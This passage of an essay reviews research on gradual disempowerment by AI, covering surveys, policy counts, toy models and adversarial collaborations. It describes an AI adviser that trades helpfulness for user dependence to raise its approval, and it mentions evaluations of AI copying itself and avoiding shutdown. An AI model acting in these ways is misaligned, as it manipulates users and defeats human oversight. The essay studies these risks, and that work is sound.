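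| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses, only the two figures in the top row and the +0.18 were still statistically significant. All three are increases, so if anything the existential headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms too. The −0.42 supports the critics and only just missed significance, but the fall didn't reappear in June, when the sample was larger. The June estimate and its P value imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as May's but not a very small one. In June, people in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

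This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about budgets and laws, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while a committee with time for one hearing has to choose a subject. The experiments also can't show the effects of years of coverage, since participants saw only five headlines and answered a questionnaire immediately afterwards. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* is less careful when it cites the experiments and says the claim of distraction is simply untrue.

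### News, summits and federal documents

Evidence about what journalists and governments do is less direct, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved without the warnings. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news articles in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted the effects into six categories, of which societal risks came first, existential risks fifth and environmental risks last. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, but the missing articles would have to be very different from the rest for existential risks to have dominated the coverage.

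Funding didn't obviously dry up either. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years.

The AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments could handle present harms better than the summit could. They may be right, but the summit had a fixed number of sessions, and present harms got fewer of them.

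The most recent evidence on policy comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026). Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues used a language model to record which risks each of 684 US federal documents on AI mentioned and whether it set out specific measures. The documents were proposed or enacted between January 2020 and January 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
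|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |

More than twice as many documents mention discrimination as mention AI pursuing its own goals. Apart from competition, the subjects closest to gradual disempowerment rank near the bottom, and a topic with 16 mentions and no detailed measures can't have displaced much else from the federal agenda. But Hung and colleagues studied attention, not whether the measures work. They also left out general laws, such as those against discrimination, which apply to AI without naming it. Their counts combine all six years, so they don't show whether attention to discrimination rose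 or fell after the warnings of 2023.

### Davidson's case for waiting

Among safety researchers, Davidson gives the clearest reason to postpone structural work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that work on AI takeover and AI-enabled coups is urgent because by the time people can see one coming, it may be too late to stop it, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing to bring it about. If people instead lose influence over years, researchers can watch it happen, understand it far better than they do now, and use more capable AI to help them respond. Everyone would also have an enormous incentive to fix the problem if they were about to lose everything. He suggests "punting" structural work until the process is under way, when he agrees it will be worth doing.

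The argument is persuasive as applied to research. An economist who wants to know whether boards can overrule AI managers has to guess today, but in ten years she may be able to study hundreds of such firms. If AI makes her ten times as productive by then, she might do what now takes a year in about five weeks.

It is less persuasive about the response, because people may have an incentive to act without being able to. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument about superintelligence, that humanity will pass many checkpoints at which it can still change course. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't simply notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think that checkpoints after a superintelligence exists are unpromising, because it could manipulate the people meant to intervene. A gradual process has no such dividing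 line, but people may still have less leverage at each checkpoint than at the one before.

The AI systems that are supposed to help may not be much use either. In Davidson's own scenario, companies stop selling truthful AI. A commenter on his notes asked why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers now, when better ones are available. Another participant thought AI advisers were more likely to warn that everyone would die than that the future would be much worse than it could have been. If so, the milder and more plausible kinds of disempowerment would come without warning.

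Some choices are also hard to undo. Davidson says he would want any company run entirely by AI to have a human owner, unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. If a country let AI systems own companies first and looked for that evidence later, those systems would have money to spend on keeping the law unchanged. His proposal to give everyone an invested share of AI taxes also depends on voters still having the power to pass it. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* pointed out to him that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson replied that this would concentrate wealth among the people who could invest, rather than hand it to AI. He is probably right, but that concentration is still a reason to act early, because people left out at the start would find it harder to catch up later.

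Waiting therefore makes more sense for theory than for ownership rules or baseline measurements. Nobody in 2040 will be able to record how often officials overruled their software in 2026. But defenders can't justify every structural project by mentioning lock-in. They have to say which decision will be hard to reverse and roughly when it will be made, and they should also consider that a bad early rule can be hard to reverse.

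### What diversion would require

For structural work to do harm by diverting effort, at least some of that effort must be transferable, and the work it displaces must be worth more. Suppose a fraction $t$ of the effort would otherwise have gone to misalignment or misuse, where each unit is worth $v_m$, while a unit of structural work is worth $v_s$. Structural work then costs more than it gives when

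$$t\,v_m > v_s$$

If a quarter of the effort is transferable, the displaced work has to be more than four times as valuable.

There seems to be no published count of researchers or grants that have moved from misalignment to structural risk. Some movement does happen, since Duvenaud has worked on both. Money is easier to redirect than people, and a foundation with a fixed budget for AI safety has to choose between the two. But a historian who studies how the British aristocracy lost power would be unlikely to test models instead. Google DeepMind left structural risks out of its safety plan on the grounds that a developer can do little about them, which also suggests that the two kinds of work need different people.

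The closest available data are on the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field. However, about half of authors with at least two papers had used vocabulary from both fields, so the barrier may be more about whom people work with than what they are able to do.

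Whether the displaced work is worth more than structural research depends partly on how dangerous each risk is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 and asked them to revise their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasoning. The experts estimated that, if organisations carried on as they were, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 21.5% from dangerous AI capabilities, 18% from concentration of power, and about 17% each from competition between developers and from misalignment. With cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7% for competition and 9% for misalignment, but only to 11% for concentration of power.

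These figures don't support the idea that structural dangers are minor. They are also a poor guide to gradual disempowerment, because the experts counted a loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, looked only five years ahead, and used a definition of concentrated power in which some humans win. The experts also rated only risks within their own expertise, and specialists may overrate the dangers they study.

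The best place for one more researcher depends on more than how likely each risk is. Davidson guesses that the gradual problem is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment. If thirty times as many people worked on misalignment, and the value of an extra researcher fell in proportion to the size of the field, one more person would still do three times as much good on the gradual problem. But Duvenaud thinks it is much harder to make progress on steering a whole civilisation, and that difficulty could easily cancel the advantage. Nobody has good numbers for any of this, so the claims that structural work wastes talent and that it is the best use of talent are both guesses.

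Some projects address both structural and more concrete risks. Saeri and colleagues told the experts in their survey to think of competition as a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. An agreement that slowed the race would reduce that danger and give people more time to notice that they were losing influence.

### Starting from visible harms

Gradual accounts could also bring the ethics and safety communities closer together, because they begin with harms that people can already see. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when people hear about lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Those harms are the early stages of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and Kasirzadeh's scenario also starts from present harms.

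Researchers who study the same subject may still have different priorities. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system that wrongly refuses some claims. An ethics researcher wants the claimants to get their money and to know which groups the errors hit hardest. A researcher worried about disempowerment wants to know whether officials still notice the errors and can still reverse them. Both could answer their questions from the same case records. But if the second researcher treated the claimants only as an early warning about humanity's future, the ethics critics would have good reason to complain again.

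## What more rigorous research would look like

Researchers could address many of the criticisms by changing how they work. Most of the changes below have an example to copy, in this field or another.

### A scenario with no missing steps

The LessWrong reader who listed three conditions asked Kulveit and colleagues for a "simple caricature scenario", which nobody seems to have written yet. It had to start from a world like ours, proceed by plausible steps, and end with AI systems colonising the stars in pursuit of values that no human endorses, while the remaining humans slowly starved. It could not end with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians in charge. The reader called this an existence proof, a mathematical term for showing that something exists by producing an example. An essay on a different AI danger had persuaded the reader that at least one bad outcome was vaguely plausible,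 because it told a concrete story.

Published outlines are much less detailed than that. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces gradual loss of control to a hazard (AI systems with general capabilities), an event (AI displaces human labour) and a consequence (humans lose autonomy). Its flowchart goes on to include people who can't afford to survive. It doesn't show anyone making decisions, so a critic can't ask whether those decisions make sense. Davidson's own attempts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* come closer because they give companies and customers motives, but he was trying to build a case that he found unlikely.

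A short attempt at a scenario shows how hard it is to explain why people don't correct a bad outcome. A pension fund lets an AI system vote its shares, because the system costs less than analysts and earns better returns. The companies it invests in also have AI managers, who want to reinvest all the profits, since rivals that reinvest grow faster. The fund's AI votes in favour, because the trustees judge it by the value of the shares, which keeps rising. Each of these choices is plausible. But the fund has to pay its pensioners, so the trustees tell the AI to vote for dividends, and the writer has to explain why they don't get them. Perhaps parliament has restricted dividends so that the country doesn't fall behind a rival. Then the writer has to explain why voters, many of them pensioners, accept this.

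The reader's ending is harsher than the thesis requires. If the pensioners got their money but nobody could change what the companies did, that would still be disempowerment, and the story would be easier to write. A finished story would also show only that the outcome is possible. Extra detail can make a story feel more likely while giving it more ways to be wrong, so scenario writers should attach a probability to each step.

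### A toy model

A mathematical model lets a critic reject one assumption at a time. Let human influence $H$ run from 1, when people can fully steer their institutions, to 0, when they can't steer them at all. Suppose that it changes over time, measured in years, according to

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -aA + r(1-H)$$

Here $A$ is AI adoption, from 0 to 1, $a$ is how fast full adoption erodes influence, and $r$ is the strength of the corrective response, such as protest or regulation. The response grows as people lose influence, so the model includes the negative feedback that Jedlička found missing.

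The two terms cancel and influence stops changing at $H = 1 - aA/r$. With $a = 0.1$ and $A = 1$, influence settles at 0.5 if $r = 0.2$. If $r = 0.05$, the formula gives $-1$, so influence falls to zero, after about 14 years if it starts at 1. Under full adoption, people keep some influence only if $r$ is greater than $a$. If two people accept this model but disagree about whether people would keep any influence, they disagree about the ratio of $r$ to $a$, and settling that requires measuring it.

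Waiting to see what happens would be a slow way to do that, because the safe and disastrous cases barely differ at first. Influence is 0.91 in the safe case and 0.90 in the disastrous one after one year, and 0.57 and 0.21 after ten years. Researchers would do better to estimate $r$ separately, for example from how long past governments took to restore rights or bargaining power that people had lost.

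The toy model leaves out the most important part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which is that people who have lost influence are less able to win it back. We can add this by making the response $rH(1-H)$, so that it weakens as $H$ nears zero. Then $r = 0.2$ is no longer enough to keep influence from falling to zero, because $r$ has to be more than four times $a$. With $r = 0.5$, influence settles at about 0.72, but if a shock pushes it below about 0.28, it falls to zero.

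The change also lets the model represent a permanent loss. In the original model, people start to recover as soon as they stop using AI, whereas in the revised one, influence that has reached zero stays there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also distinguishes a low level of agency at one moment from a permanent loss.

Both versions also hold adoption fixed, although dissatisfied people might use less AI. Both represent humanity with a single number, $H$, so a democracy and a dictatorship could have the same value.

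### Published models

In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) do let adoption change. They model a person who faces many similar tasks, does some of them and delegates the rest to AI. The person's skill runs from 0 to 1, improves with practice and decays without it. If the person always delegates the same share, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. At the decay rate they use in their illustrations, someone who always delegates half of the tasks ends up with a skill of one third.

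If people instead delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation. Two people who start out almost the same can end up at opposite extremes, and better AI widens the range of starting points that lead to lost skill. AI assistance can improve someone's results at first and still leave them worse off than if they had never had it.

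Huang and Vishnoi then change their assumptions one by one, letting people overestimate the AI, learn from its answers or have several skills. The model still has the same two end points, although people who learn from the AI keep some skill even at the worse one. Huang and Vishnoi say that the model describes general patterns and isn't calibrated to real behaviour, and they explain which data would support or challenge it. This is close to what critics have asked for, but the model concerns one person's skill, and people without that skill could still vote.

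*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies something closer to implicit alignment. In its model, families of AI systems compete to spread. An aligned system uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses all of them to copy itself. Systems that share the same software and computers can all fail at once, and humans help to restore them. Serving humans makes a family grow more slowly, so it gives the family an advantage only if humans prefer to restore the families that have served them.

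This gives a more precise version of the claim that societies serve people because societies need them. If every AI family benefits equally from a thriving human population, no family gains by contributing to it. Depending on people gives AI families a reason to serve them only if people can identify and reward the families that help, and if AI systems can't easily restore themselves. Checking which families help takes effort, and since everyone shares the benefits, each person has a reason to leave it to others. Researchers could study each of these conditions separately. For example, they could see whether customers return after a service failure to the supplier that treated them best or to the cheapest one.

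AI's dependence on people can protect them even when it doesn't give AI enough reason to serve them. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so AI declines too and does less harm. In the model, AI then never drives the human population to zero. But Lo and Zhao measure human welfare by population size, so a large, comfortable population with no control over its institutions would count as a success. The model therefore covers only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

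### An adviser that can only talk

The most careful formal work on losing control concerns a single person. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman of McGill University considers an AI system that can only give advice. Some safety researchers have proposed confining AI in this way because people can always ignore advice. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't work out the route alone.

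His main variable is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, $\varepsilon$, which changes from one round of conversation to the next:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t + \eta\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Reliance fades at rate $\delta$ and grows by $\eta$ when a message encourages dependence. In each round the adviser chooses between the most helpful answer, for which $\eta$ is zero, and a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The adviser's reward is users' approval, which rises with their reliance, so building reliance gives up some reward now for more later.

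In his numerical example, a reliance-building message reduces the approval the adviser receives by 0.1 points now and increases it by 0.01 points in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before, and reliance doesn't fade. A message sent at the start of a 15-round conversation gains back about 0.097 points, too little to be worth sending, but in a 16-round conversation it gains back about 0.102, which is enough. The best strategy changes although the adviser's reward stays the same. If the relationship has no set end, his formulas imply that the adviser should build reliance for 64 rounds in a row, until the person follows it about 47% of the time, and then simply answer.

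Oberman uses the model to compare safeguards. A check at launch fails because the conversation later changes the level of reliance it measured. A firm cap on reliance limits how much a person can lose from then on. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build dependence. Neither the cap nor the wipe undoes past harm, and both prevent some useful help.

The numbers are illustrative, so they don't show that 15 messages are safe. The result also depends on the assumption that people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. A company could test this assumption by using its own records to compare how new and long-standing users rate the same answers.

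Oberman acknowledges several simplifications. In his model, the adviser doesn't change what the person wants, and the person's own abilities don't decay. People either follow the advice or ignore it, whereas a real driver might infer from an odd turn that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. The guarantees also apply to only one relationship at a time. Somebody has to impose the cap, and the cap may not hold for a whole society if regulators rely on the same advisers, which is the case Kulveit and colleagues are asking about.

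### Agreeing on a test beforehand

Researchers can still argue over a model's parameters after the data arrive. Researchers in other fields reduce this problem by preregistering studies, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results. For gradual disempowerment, researchers would publish in advance what findings would disconfirm the hypothesis, and by what date.

Scientists who disagree can also design decisive tests together, which is how Mellers, Yuan and colleagues define adversarial collaboration in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with introducing the term and urges believers and sceptics to try the method.

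Political psychologists have used adversarial collaboration to test whose beliefs are most rigid. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), researchers with competing views agreed to define rigidity as failing to update beliefs on evidence. They then ran two preregistered American studies, with 6,181 participants in total, to test whether conservatives are more rigid, whether left and right are equally rigid, and whether people at both extremes are more rigid. The differences were very small, which gave little support to strong claims from any side.

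AI forecasting has one substantial example, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, in which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). In April and May 2023 they spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. Based on the participants' own estimates, the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

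The exercise still helped clarify the disagreement. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding one another. They also found that they disagreed about how well society would respond to AI's dangers, which the toy model represents as $r$. Half of the worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI.

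We learn much less from it about gradual disempowerment. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so a humanity that was rich and numerous but had no say over its future wouldn't count. They did ask when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". The median answer was 2045 among the worried and 2450 among the sceptics. But a commenter asked whether displacement included people deferring to AI advisers that faithfully represent them, and without an answer it is hard to interpret either date. AI's near-term economic effects did little to divide the groups, so job statistics may not be the best subject for a shared test.

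There seems to have been no adversarial collaboration on gradual disempowerment. One could start with a defender who thinks it is 40% likely and a critic who thinks it is 4% likely. They could study whether boards in the most automated firms will usually fail when they try to reverse an AI system's decision. The defender thinks boards will usually fail with 60% probability, and would move to 50% on gradual disempowerment if they do and 25% if they don't. The critic gives this result a 10% probability, and would move to 22% or 2%. These estimates follow Bayes' rule, since each person's possible new estimates, weighted by how likely they think each result is, average to their current one. The gap between them would narrow from 36 points to 28 if boards usually fail, and to 23 if they don't.

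Such a test works best if the disagreement is about facts. *Why They Disagree*, which analysed arguments about AI from Lex Fridman's podcast, concludes that disputes over AI risk are mostly about causes and predictions rather than morals. But Barnett would welcome some futures that Kulveit and colleagues call catastrophic, and no experiment can settle that disagreement.

### Co-authors from other disciplines

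Researchers who borrow a theory from another field could write with a co-author who works on it. A political scientist who studied oil states would probably have told Kulveit and colleagues about the long statistical dispute over those states. Such collaboration could also address Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios use social science "only superficially". The forecasting study had authors from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Wharton business school. There seems to be no comparable study of gradual disempowerment by AI researchers and specialists in oil states or protest movements.

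*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) shows why this matters. Its three authors all work in a department of electrical engineering, and they use the same pair of equations for education, medicine, navigation and aviation. They conclude that human ability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. To place current AI on this scale, they divide its scores on four tests by experts' scores, which puts GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023, already past the threshold.

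Park and colleagues' main evidence is that their model closely fits 15-year-olds' mathematics scores in 15 countries, using internet adoption as a proxy for how much students delegate. An education researcher would probably object that being online is different from delegating homework, and that the pandemic closed schools before the 2022 tests. They acknowledge that they used a single result in each field to estimate how fast people forget, which left no data to check the estimate.

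Co-authors from different fields aren't a complete solution. Frey is an economist and Osborne a machine learning researcher, and readers still took their 47% figure as a forecast of lost jobs.

### What counting leaves out

All of these standards favour whatever is easy to count. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as humans' share of all labour income, and assumes that human wages decline exponentially as AI takes over the work. On this definition, people who owned every company would have no economic power once they stopped earning wages. The definition is exact, but it leaves out ownership, the question on which Davidson and Kulveit disagree most.

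A good score can also be misleading. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) proposes a single computable measure of welfare for judging AI policy, but acknowledges that the score could stay above the acceptable minimum while the economy shrank because people without wages were buying less. A government that relied on this score to manage AI might react too late.

Data on wages, test scores and approval ratings exist because somebody already had a reason to record them. We mostly learn whether people can still change their institutions when they try. Some of those attempts will be unusual events, such as a strike or a shareholder rebellion, that a yearly average would hide. Historians and interviewers can study those events without a formula.
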